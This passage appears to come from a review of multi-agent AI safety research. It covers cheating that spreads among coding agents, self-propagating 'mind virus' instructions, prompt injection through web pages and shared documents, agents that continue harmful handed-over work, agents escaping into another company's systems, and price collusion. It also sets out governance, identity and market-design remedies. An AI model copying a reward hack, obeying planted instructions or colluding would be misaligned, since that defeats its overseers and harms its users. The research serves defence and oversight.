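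Those figures don't prove copying. Teammates ran on the same model and faced the same faulty test, so whatever led one to cheat would probably have led the others to cheat too. In later experiments Vaid therefore wrote the record in advance, often with code from a real cheater, and changed one feature of it at a time between groups. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The groups were otherwise identical, so the change to the record must have caused the increase.

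The finding that agents rarely cheated alone holds only under some instructions. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and nothing to copy, 30 of 68 single Luna agents (44%) cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record did. The sentence was enough to start the cheating, which then spread as agents copied one another.

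The evidence is also narrower than it appears from the totals. Luna accounts for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, and Vaid counted an agent again in every round it played. Five of the six commercial models came from OpenAI, and all five copied the cheat. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Claude models do not consistently resist cheating better than OpenAI's. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models to cheat at coding, then gave their code to 14 other models as examples. After five examples from one of these cheaters, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 74% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. GPT-5.5 cheated more on retries, which a test limited to first attempts would have missed. When its first attempt failed and it could try again after reading the error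 report, it cheated in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten.

### What rejection changed, and how long the habit lasted

Vaid expected approval to drive the copying, and it partly did. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected, probably because the record also showed them how to do it. Every correct program fails, so a teammate's cheat may be the only working code an agent can see.

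In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. For this experiment, Vaid doesn't describe a comparison group of agents that saw no cheat. In other experiments, the share of agents that cheated with nothing to copy ranged from 0% to 44%, so it's hard to say how many of these agents were copying.

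The habit carried over to a new problem mainly while the earlier problem was in an agent's context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so a new conversation removed most of the effect. Training a model on records full of accepted cheats might produce a more lasting habit, but Vaid didn't test that.

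### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code its six neighbours had written in the previous round, with none of it marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to choose. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

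This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours in later rounds. About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated in the first round, but only six agents were next to the planted cheater, so it can't explain most of the early cheating. In a further experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Seeing honest work fail can apparently start cheating even when there is no cheat to copy, which may explain the other early cases.

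On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a cheat that spreads through a network on one task may not spread on another.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, the simplest version multiplies the number of agents that read each output by the share that adopt what they read. If five agents read each output and 30% adopt the behaviour, each case causes 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 more on average, and the tenth round of copying produces about 58 new cases. If only 15% adopt it, each case causes 0.75 more, and the behaviour dies out after an average of four cases, including the original.

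Luck matters while cases are few. Even when *R* is 1.5, a single case has about a 32% chance of eventually dying out if its five readers decide independently.

Hu and colleagues derive a version for agents that learn from one another's passing code:

*R* = *kθ* / *u*

Here *k* is the number of examples each agent reads, *θ* is its chance of cheating when exactly one example is a cheat, and *u* is its chance of passing when none is. Honest solutions lower *R* because they compete with cheats for places among the examples. If agents read five examples, *θ* is 10% and they solve 80% of tasks honestly, *R* is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, and cheating fades. If the tasks are harder and they solve only 25% honestly, *R* is 2 and cheating grows, even though *θ* is still 10%. In Vaid's experiments no honest program could pass, so conditions were close to ideal for cheating to spread.

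Hu and colleagues tested this with chains in which each agent learned from the one before, so only the first agent saw the original cheater's code. On hard tasks, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro grew along some chains. Agents also added comments to the code justifying the cheat, and these became more common and more persuasive with each step. When the examples included such comments, the estimated *R* was above 1.

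### Where the analogy fails

Agents may wait until several others agree before accepting an idea, whereas one carrier is often enough to pass on a disease. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked small open models whether they accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and told them how many of ten peers already did. The chance of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, staying low until enough peers agreed and then rising steeply. A plausible forecast had an even chance of acceptance when three expert peers agreed, but needed more than nine unreliable peers to reach the same chance. One believer might therefore convince nobody while six convince everyone, and no single value of *R* describes both cases.

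Such beliefs should spread further where an agent's neighbours are also connected to one another, because the agent then hears the same claim from several of them. In simulations with 30 agents, the belief reached an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. Vaid found slightly less cheating in clustered networks (26%) than in random ones (34%), though the experiment was too small to be sure of the difference. These opposite patterns would make sense if agents copy a cheat after seeing one working example but adopt a belief only when several peers support it.

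Recovery also differs, because erasing an agent's context can cure it instantly but gives it no immunity. A group may also keep a belief after the original source is gone. Banerjee and Moghaddas added permanent believers until every agent agreed, then removed them, and the remaining agents kept the belief.

### Ideas that ask agents to pass them on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead agents to spread them, whereas an agent that copies a cheat has no particular reason to recruit others. The researchers gave one agent in a team of six programmers instructions to promote an idea, and allowed it only to send messages. A language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions, keeping the versions that spread best. The researchers counted a teammate as infected if, at the end, its private notes clearly advocated the idea.

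Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whale welfare, wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash spread the idea that AI systems should dominate people, but those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did not. Even the successful ideas seldom spread far when the agent that introduced them could reach only one teammate and had to rely on it to tell the others.

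To see whether an idea could travel further, the researchers had agents meet in pairs and erased each conversation afterwards. An idea survived only if an agent had written it into its files. If each carrier passes the idea to a share *p* of the agents it meets, the idea tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* others, that is, when each passes it to more than one agent on average (*R* above 1).

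The researchers used this setting to test messages that asked agents to do something, such as create a file promoting a cryptocurrency. How well a message spread depended heavily on where agents stored it. Agents that saved it in an editable file that forms part of their standing instructions infected 55% of the agents they met, so the number of infected agents would grow if each met two others. Agents that saved it elsewhere infected only 17%, so each would have to meet six.

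Beliefs also changed as agents retold them. One message originally promoted American dominance but came to express concern for the Linux systems the agents ran on. It kept spreading, though not in a form its creator would have wanted. The most stable messages included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found no good evidence of such chains on Moltbook. Several posts there included instructions for agents to repeat them. In the clearest case, seven synchronised accounts wrote most of the copies, and the other agents stopped soon after those accounts did. A few agents had followed the post's instructions, but apparently no others had copied it from them.

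The researchers call the danger real but limited, which seems fair for the messages they tested. Other routes may be harder to block. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack on personal assistants that never contact one another and share only the documents their users exchange. With help from an outside server, the attack reached 60–80% of the agents in larger simulations. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent towards a concept using words unrelated to that concept. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents but didn't disappear.

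### An epidemic account of losing control

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) applies the same reasoning to serious misbehaviour, with the July incident as one of its motivating cases. It divides the process into mutation, in which an agent occasionally does something unsafe without any example, contagion, in which other agents copy it, and recovery, in which some agents are corrected or stopped before they can pass it on. Here *R* is the number of agents that a misbehaving agent reaches before it is stopped, multiplied by the share that copy it.

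Rare mistakes matter more in a large population. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of starting something unsafe, 30,000 independent decisions have about a 95% chance of starting it at least once. Lowering the chance per decision delays an outbreak but doesn't change how far it spreads once it begins.

To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues had a model with weakened safeguards begin a harmful task and stop just before the harmful action. They then gave the unfinished work to another agent with only the instruction "Continue". Across 20 scenarios and four models, agents caused harm in 0–5% of ordinary tasks, 10–90% of cases where they were directly asked for the harmful action, and 40–95% of cases where they inherited the unfinished work. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused harm in 40% of cases with direct requests and 85% of cases with inherited work. Testing how an agent responds to harmful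 requests may therefore reveal little about how it handles another agent's unfinished work.

The experiment covers only one handover, so it doesn't show continued spread from agent to agent. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many agents a real carrier would reach, or how quickly anyone would stop it. They also ran each scenario only once per condition. Finding no harm in 20 ordinary tasks is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%, so the mutations they call "rare" may not be rare.

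### Which interventions worked

Vaid's experiments give the most detailed comparison of ways to stop cheating from spreading.

| Intervention | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Honest agent's note in the record of accepted work | 96% | 93% |
| One warning in the team chat, before any acceptance | 76% | 15% |
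| Two warnings in the team chat, before any acceptance | 76% | 2.5% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already had. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat is never marked as accepted. This is sensible where hidden tests exist, although they can be faulty too.

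A warning worked even better against mind viruses. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to agents' instructions, telling them to be wary of ideas that come with a request to pass them on. They then tried more than 150 new messages designed to get past the warning, and none spread beyond one handover. Some agents even persuaded the agent carrying the message to delete it. But the test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and the warning works because these messages have to include a request to repeat them. Cheating code and Weckbecker and colleagues' hidden bias include no such request, so the same paragraph might have no effect on them.

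Code review reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. When Hu and colleagues asked agents to check their own work, every model they tested cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats, and several let almost none through, but the strictest also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers approved more cheats when they learned that the code had passed the tests.

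Cutting off contact doesn't depend on an agent's judgment. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate agent environments could exchange data under the default settings of a popular testing tool, and that turning off the receiver's network access stopped it. Agents that have to work together need some contact, so it may be better to focus on the agents with the most connections. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that measuring how agents respond to their contacts can help predict how far a post spreads and identify whose behaviour matters most. In uneven networks, those are the best-connected agents. These findings are preliminary because the study used one model and four posts, and its agents had no memory.

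Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the record, where other agents could read it. Deleting the code is an obvious remedy, but it remains untested. Deletion would remove the example, though it might also hide evidence that people need to find out what went wrong.

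## Australia's framework for agents that meet across organisations

A company can delete a cheat that one of its own agents has left for the others to read, but it cannot delete one from a supplier's system. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues base their framework on this difference. They sort groups of agents into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

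| Tier | Who sets the rules | What an organisation can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Every agent, with its permissions and records | Every agent, including when it stops |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they all join | Its own agents, and whatever the others agree to share | Its own agents directly, and other agents only through the shared rules |
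| Open environments | Nobody, though some participants may adopt voluntary standards | Its own agents, and whatever strangers' agents reveal | Its own agents, and whom they deal with |

A company's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. A company can easily misjudge its tier. For example, a purchasing system built for human suppliers moves up a tier when one supplier starts using an agent to answer messages, and the buyer may not notice. Agents can also cross a boundary by themselves. OpenAI's agents began July under one company's governance and ended up inside Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had decided to deploy them there.

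Most companies are still in the first tier. The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and tightly controlled agents that dealt with outsiders. The advice for the upper tiers therefore draws more on simulations and small cases than on commercial experience.

### One purchase in three tiers

Reid and colleagues illustrate the federated tier with a company buying server hardware. The same purchase could go wrong in a different way in each tier.

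Suppose first that every agent belongs to the buyer. An IT agent asks the purchasing agent for "eight more servers like the last ones". The purchasing agent finds the most recent order, which another office placed for a different model, and buys eight of that model. This is an inter-agent communication failure. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents.

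Their main remedy is a structured handoff, in which agents fill in fixed fields such as model, quantity and delivery site. If a field is empty, the purchasing agent stops and asks. This catches missing information better than wrong information, so they also suggest checking the final order against the original request and recording what each agent inferred from the messages it received. The company can do all of this without anyone else's cooperation.

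Next, the company sends its purchasing agent to a marketplace where each supplier has a selling agent. A manager authorises the agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiations that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one company, somebody could cancel the order. In the marketplace, the supplier may already have acted on the deal, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

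To prevent such unsanctioned transactions, Reid and colleagues suggest human approval for large purchases, a cooling-off period, and a step in which both agents confirm the terms before committing. Confirming the terms would not have caught this mistake by itself, because both agents had the price right. The purchasing agent also needed to check its current limit, and the buyer could have arranged that check alone. The marketplace's main contribution is the cooling-off period, which gives a chance to undo the deal but makes suppliers wait longer before they can safely ship.

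Half of this arrangement already exists. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers still use people.

In the last case, the agent looks for a cheaper supplier on the open internet and finds one with excellent ratings that appear to come from other agents. The seller may have written the ratings itself under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose six of ten real buyers gave the seller bad ratings, so 40% of its ratings are good. If the seller then adds 190 good ratings under invented names, 97% are good.

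The buyer can't repair the rating system, but it can cap what its agent spends with strangers, treat whatever they send as untrusted, or restrict the agent to a narrow task. Reid and colleagues also describe a more ambitious approach, in which organisations voluntarily adopt common standards and build shared registries. If every identity could be traced to a verified principal, the rating system could exclude the 190 fakes. A seller with 20 shell companies might still get 20 votes, so Reid and colleagues also suggest allowing each human only one basic credential.

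### What an identifier has to prove

Inside one company, a serial number and a good set of records may be enough to identify an agent. A supplier that has never dealt with the company needs evidence of several things:

- The agent is the one that received the identifier, and hasn't stolen or copied it.
- A real person or organisation answers for the agent.
- That principal has authorised what the agent is doing and hasn't withdrawn permission.
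- For riskier dealings, the agent runs the software that its principal says it runs.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, divide this work into parts. Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and then linking them to an agent or its actions. Certificates record claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without supervision. An agent ID is a unique identifier that can carry the certificates and the link to the person or company. Each instance has its own ID, because two instances of the same model may work for different people.

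Recognising an agent is harder than recognising a person. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, points out that an agent can't be identified by its behaviour, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time. Standards bodies mostly treat agents like other running programs and give them cryptographic credentials. But these depend on secret keys, and according to *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a key proves neither who operates an agent nor that its code is unchanged. That paper describes a prototype that checks the operator's biometrics and produces a mathematical proof of which program ran. The proof would expose a substituted program, but it couldn't guarantee good behaviour, because an unaltered agent can still read something that causes it to misbehave.

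### Who would issue it

A company can issue identifiers to its agents through the system that manages its staff accounts, and a marketplace can issue them to its members' agents. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue them. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no similar organisation to issue identifiers.

Reid and colleagues compare the missing institution to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. They think a government-funded standards body might do the same for agents, but none has taken this on. The work would be harder because an issuer of agent identifiers would have to establish who the principal is, whereas Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do in seconds.

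Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more specific design, which came out of a workshop of 25 specialists in August. Applied to the server purchase, it would work as follows:

1. The buyer registers its agent with an independent registry and shows who it is.
2. The registry issues an identifier that does not reveal the buyer's name. It also holds a profile of the agent, including its model, its principal and what it may do.
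3. The supplier decides how much to check. It might ignore identity for a cable, confirm that the identifier exists for one server, and ask for proof of authorisation for a hundred.
4. If the agent causes harm, the supplier asks the registry to trace the buyer. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process.

The identifier works like a car's licence plate, which means little to other drivers but lets the authorities find the owner. Hadfield and colleagues say industry could start without a new law or government body.

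The framework calls the identifiers "pairwise". In existing login systems, this means each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two suppliers can't combine their records of a buyer. That protects the buyer's privacy but would make Sybil attacks harder to spot, because ratings from one principal would arrive under different identifiers. The rating system would need the registry's help to match them.

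### What an identifier cannot do

An identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it and sometimes refuse agents that lack one. Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to drive adoption, since their customers want to know that somebody is responsible. Attackers will avoid showing identification wherever they can. Identifiers could have helped Hugging Face trace OpenAI's agents faster in July, but only if the agents had presented them while breaking in.

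Owners can also complicate registration by splitting an agent into several versions, cloning it or merging it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. If the purchasing agent starts five subagents to collect quotes, the registry needs to record where they came from and whether they may also buy.

Withdrawing an identifier is also difficult, because no central service is in contact with everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems handle this by making credentials expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for long-running agents. A purchasing agent that negotiates for four days would need 96 one-hour credentials.

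Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified. Agent certificates could attract dubious applicants in the same way unless somebody oversees the certifiers.

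Even reliable identifiers carry risks for honest users. Criminals could use leaked records to find agents worth attacking, and a loss of anonymity could deter whistleblowers. Investigators can also use identifiers to trace every principal involved in a failure and still not know whose agent caused it. Establishing the cause would not by itself settle who is legally liable.

### Standards in 2026

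Payment companies have moved fastest. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to shop for them, and the shop and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. Identifying agents is much easier on a card network than on the open internet, because the network has already identified its members and bound them to its rules.

For other dealings, *AI Identity* lists A2A and the Model Context Protocol, and pairs the second with OAuth, the technology that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token works for one service, so it can't connect an agent's actions across several.

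NIST, the US standards institute, has begun a series of non-binding blog posts on agent identity. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) covered design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. The US government has no unified way to establish the identity of its own AI agents across agencies, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

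Many other organisations are involved, including the W3C and the IETF, which set standards for the web and the internet. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the two than one might expect. Reid and colleagues worry more that companies selling agents may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently. Both can be right, because companies may still build incompatible products even when standards bodies divide their work clearly.

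The trade press article *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) surveys efforts to close the gap between identity and authority, including those of GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers. In the marketplace purchase, for example, the supplier could have known exactly which agent it was dealing with, and whose it was, and still have accepted an order that the buyer no longer authorised.

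### Thresholds for extra duties

Governments may not want to impose the same duties on a shop with two agents and a bank with 20,000. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy, released a memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent systems. The memo grew out of a Paris workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The foundation's announcement, *New Memo*, lists five areas for action: identifying agents, evaluating how they interact, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents, and rewarding good behaviour through tools such as insurance and procurement rules. The announcement does not specify a quantity that would trigger a duty. It is also unsettled who should carry out these actions, which is one of the topics of the foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*.

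In the Australian framework, Reid and colleagues propose limits on how many subagents run at once, how fast agents act and how much they spend. They also want marketplaces to watch for independent agents whose prices move together. A regulator could attach duties to any of these, but each is awkward to measure.

Agents can be hard to count, even though their number seems the simplest measure. OpenAI meant to keep its 1,200 agents apart, so under a rule based on the size of connected groups, nobody would have counted them as a group until someone noticed the message board. Short-lived agents are also hard to count. A company that runs 50 subagents for one minute each over an hour has used 50 agents, but on average fewer than one was running at a time.

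Spending and speed are easier because each company can measure its own, but companies can learn little from these figures about how agents interact. For example, a hundred buyers could each stay below the limit and together empty a supplier's warehouse.

Checking for matching prices would come closest to detecting the group behaviour itself, but it would produce many false alarms, since a rise in the cost of memory chips can make every server supplier raise its prices on the same day. If agents colluded in one market out of 1,000, a monitor that caught 90% of collusion but wrongly flagged 5% of honest markets would raise about 56 false alarms for every real case it caught. Such an alarm might justify looking more closely, but would hardly justify suspending anybody's agents.

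There is also a conflict over secrecy. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic brakes when agents together use too much of a shared resource, and they want the trigger hidden so that agents can't learn to stay just below it. But a company can't comply with a legal duty unless it knows when the duty begins. Regulators might have to publish the thresholds for registration and reporting while letting marketplaces keep their emergency triggers private.

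Thresholds for single AI systems have had similar problems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes discussions in which participants agreed that a threshold is useful when somebody can assess a system against it, but noted that new, general-purpose systems come with little data on past incidents. Incidents could also trigger a response, and Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that this requires clarity about what counts as an incident, including patterns of incidents, and about who has which data at each stage. In an open population of agents, each company might see only one odd transaction, so nobody would see the pattern.

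### What the framework leaves out

Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction, so their framework doesn't cover two people's personal agents haggling over a used car. This is a serious gap, because consumers can start using an agent without a risk department's approval. The report includes personal agents as customers of companies, but leaves the failures that might arise among them for future work.

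The framework also excludes cases where a person breaks the agreed rules. It covers a selling agent that starts lying on its own initiative, but not one whose owner told it to lie, and the buyer would often be unable to tell the difference. The framework only briefly discusses the broader loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, on the grounds that this loss builds up from many handovers that each look reasonable and well controlled.

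The report makes no policy recommendations, and the government that funded it is not committed to any course of action. The report also doesn't prescribe controls for companies, which must weigh the cost of each control against the harm it might prevent. It identifies jobs that no company can do alone, such as issuing and revoking identifiers across an open population or stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms, but leaves the question of whether the state should step in to lawmakers and legal scholars. Reid and colleagues come closest to advice when they warn that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build now than after large populations of agents have developed without it, but they don't say which part a government should fund first.

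## Google DeepMind's proposal for markets designed for agents

Reid and colleagues left open who should build the infrastructure that agents with different owners will share. Researchers at Google DeepMind go further and propose designing whole markets for agents, with rules that every agent must accept before it can trade. Developers have yet to work out many of these rules in practice, but experiments with simulated markets give some idea of what the rules would have to prevent.

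### The sandbox economy

In computing, a sandbox is an isolated space where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be designed or arise by accident, and its boundary with the human economy may be closed or open to varying degrees.

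A company that tests its agents by having them trade with play money has deliberately built a closed sandbox. Agents that shop on ordinary websites with their owners' cards form an open, unplanned one, which is hardly a sandbox at all because they are taking part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect this second outcome unless something changes, and worry that a crisis among agents would then spread to everyone else. One precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a large automated sale interacted with high-frequency trading programs, and US markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) also cites the crash as a warning.

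A completely closed market would be safe, but the researchers think it would be useless, so they look for ways to partly open it. One way is to give agents a separate currency. If two people's assistants try to book the same hotel room, one can give way in exchange for credits from the other, then later spend them on something its owner cares about more. People could exchange credits for ordinary money only at supervised points. If the credits suddenly lost their value, the damage would mostly stay inside the market, as long as people weren't relying on them as savings.

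### Four layers and one purchase

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which introduced the patchwork AGI hypothesis, develops this idea into four layers of safeguards.

| Layer | Purpose | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or expensive | Gated access to the outside world, registered identities, bonds, taxes, automatic brakes |
| Safety of each agent | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests of resistance to attack, reliable ways to stop an agent |
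| Monitoring | Catch what the rules did not foresee | Tracking of risky patterns, human overseers, deliberate test attacks |
| Regulation | Hold owners to account from outside | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

Suppose a chain of bakeries wants a forecast of next month's sales, and its agent hires a forecasting agent for $500. One of the web pages the forecasting agent reads contains hidden instructions for agents to send any sales data they hold to an outside address.

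The market's design provides several chances to stop this. The forecaster's owner had to register it under a permanent identifier and declare its role as a data analyst, which lets it read the bakeries' sales figures but not access their bank account. The forecaster can reach the web only through a gateway that screens incoming and outgoing traffic. Its owner has also deposited a bond of, say, $2,000, and the market holds back the $500 until an AI judge confirms that the forecast meets the contract. A log records each step, and every entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without being detected.

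If the gateway misses the hidden text, the forecaster itself should recognise the attack. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to pass tests of their ability to recognise such attacks before entering the market, and again as the tests improve. They would also require that authorised overseers be able to stop an agent and any subagents it has started elsewhere.

If the forecaster obeys the text anyway, monitoring software might detect an unusual flow of data. It could slow down that agent or, in a serious case, pause all non-essential trading until someone works out what happened. Finally, the bakeries receive the forfeited bond, an insurer may cover further losses, and the forecaster's owner pays a higher premium from then on.

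But by then the sales data has gone. Regulation works mainly beforehand, by giving owners a financial reason to choose a safer agent. It doesn't stop this failure the way a gateway can, so the four layers are not all filters that a failure must pass through in turn.

### Whether the layers add up

Tomašev and colleagues accept that no single safeguard will be enough. They argue that the layers would be robust together if their failures were "largely uncorrelated", and the protection depends heavily on that condition. Suppose, generously, that all four layers act as filters and that each misses 10% of failures. If the misses are independent, 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of failures get past all four. If every layer misses the same failures, 10% get through and three of the layers add nothing.

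The truth probably lies between these figures, but even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let far more failures through. Suppose that no layer can detect 1% of failures, and that the layers miss the other failures independently, at a rate that brings each layer's total miss rate to 10%. About 1.01% of all failures then get through, a hundred times as many as under full independence. Adding a fifth layer with the same blind spot would only reduce this to 1.00%. Testing the layers separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would still miss 10%.

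Such blind spots are likely when the same model fills several roles. In the bakery example, language models might read the web page, screen the traffic, judge the forecast and watch the log. If they are all instances of one model, text that deceives the forecaster may well deceive the others. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide the AI judges, but those bodies could easily license the same model.

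Monitors from a different model family, which Anderson recommends, would help, though models from different developers are not fully independent either. *Artificial Hivemind*, which Baronchelli cites, found that different language models give similar answers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. In that study, models from three companies searched the same 2,583 emails between agents for false claims, manipulation, threats and collusion. Each model flagged between 10.4% and 12.6% of the emails, and together they flagged 16.6%. Each therefore seems to have caught things that another missed, although some of the extra cases may be false alarms. On a small sample labelled by a person, all three models flagged fewer emails than the person did.

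Safeguards that don't rely on a language model's judgment should do more for independence. A permission system that blocks access to the bank account works even if the forecaster is deceived, and an ordinary program can restrict where an agent may send data. But these controls can't check whether a forecast is honest, so the market would still need judges for that.

### A simulated market for meals and repairs

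*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, tested how well agents trade without such rules. In the larger version of its simulated market, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wanted flautas at a restaurant with live music, for example, the customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask them questions and pay for one of their offers.

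The researchers valued a correct order at twice the usual price of the items and subtracted what the agent paid. Suppose a customer wanted flautas, which usually cost $11, from a restaurant with live music. If the agent paid $10 at a restaurant that had live music, the customer gained $12. If the restaurant had no live music, the customer lost the $10.

When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But when ordinary search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a setting that allowed little reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see.

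The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. In tests with three identical businesses, they chose the first offer 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as responding later, so businesses in such a market would gain more from responding faster than from improving what they sell.

A market's designers could try to remove this advantage by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together. The agent might then favour the offer at the top of the list, but the better models showed almost no such bias when they read search results. Market design suits this kind of problem because one rule could correct a weakness that every tested model shared.

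Resistance to manipulation varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions, while hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the cheating business. Entry tests could help by excluding the agents that are easiest to fool. All these models are over a year old, and newer ones may have neither weakness.

### Collusion on prices

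Sellers' agents may also learn not to compete. Economists explain when this pays with a simple model. Suppose that two sellers both charge a high price and each earns *c* a day. A seller that undercuts its rival earns a larger amount, *d*, for one day. The rival then retaliates, and both earn only the competitive profit, *n*, from then on. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. Keeping the high price pays if:

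*δ* ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *n*)

If *c* is $10, *d* is $14 and *n* is $6, the right-hand side is 4/8, or 0.5. A seller that values tomorrow's dollar at 50 cents or more should keep the price high, and a more impatient one should undercut. The threat of retaliation deters undercutting only if each seller notices when the other does it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions with agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent repeatedly set a price and saw its own sales and profit. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit. The agents could not send messages.

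| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the sellers differed in patience or information, but not when they differed only in the size of their model. In that case, the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. A regulator that wants variety among sellers therefore has to know which differences matter. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of the opposite case, where two sellers take pricing advice from the same model. Any tendency in the model then affects both sellers at once, even if neither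 considers what the other will do.

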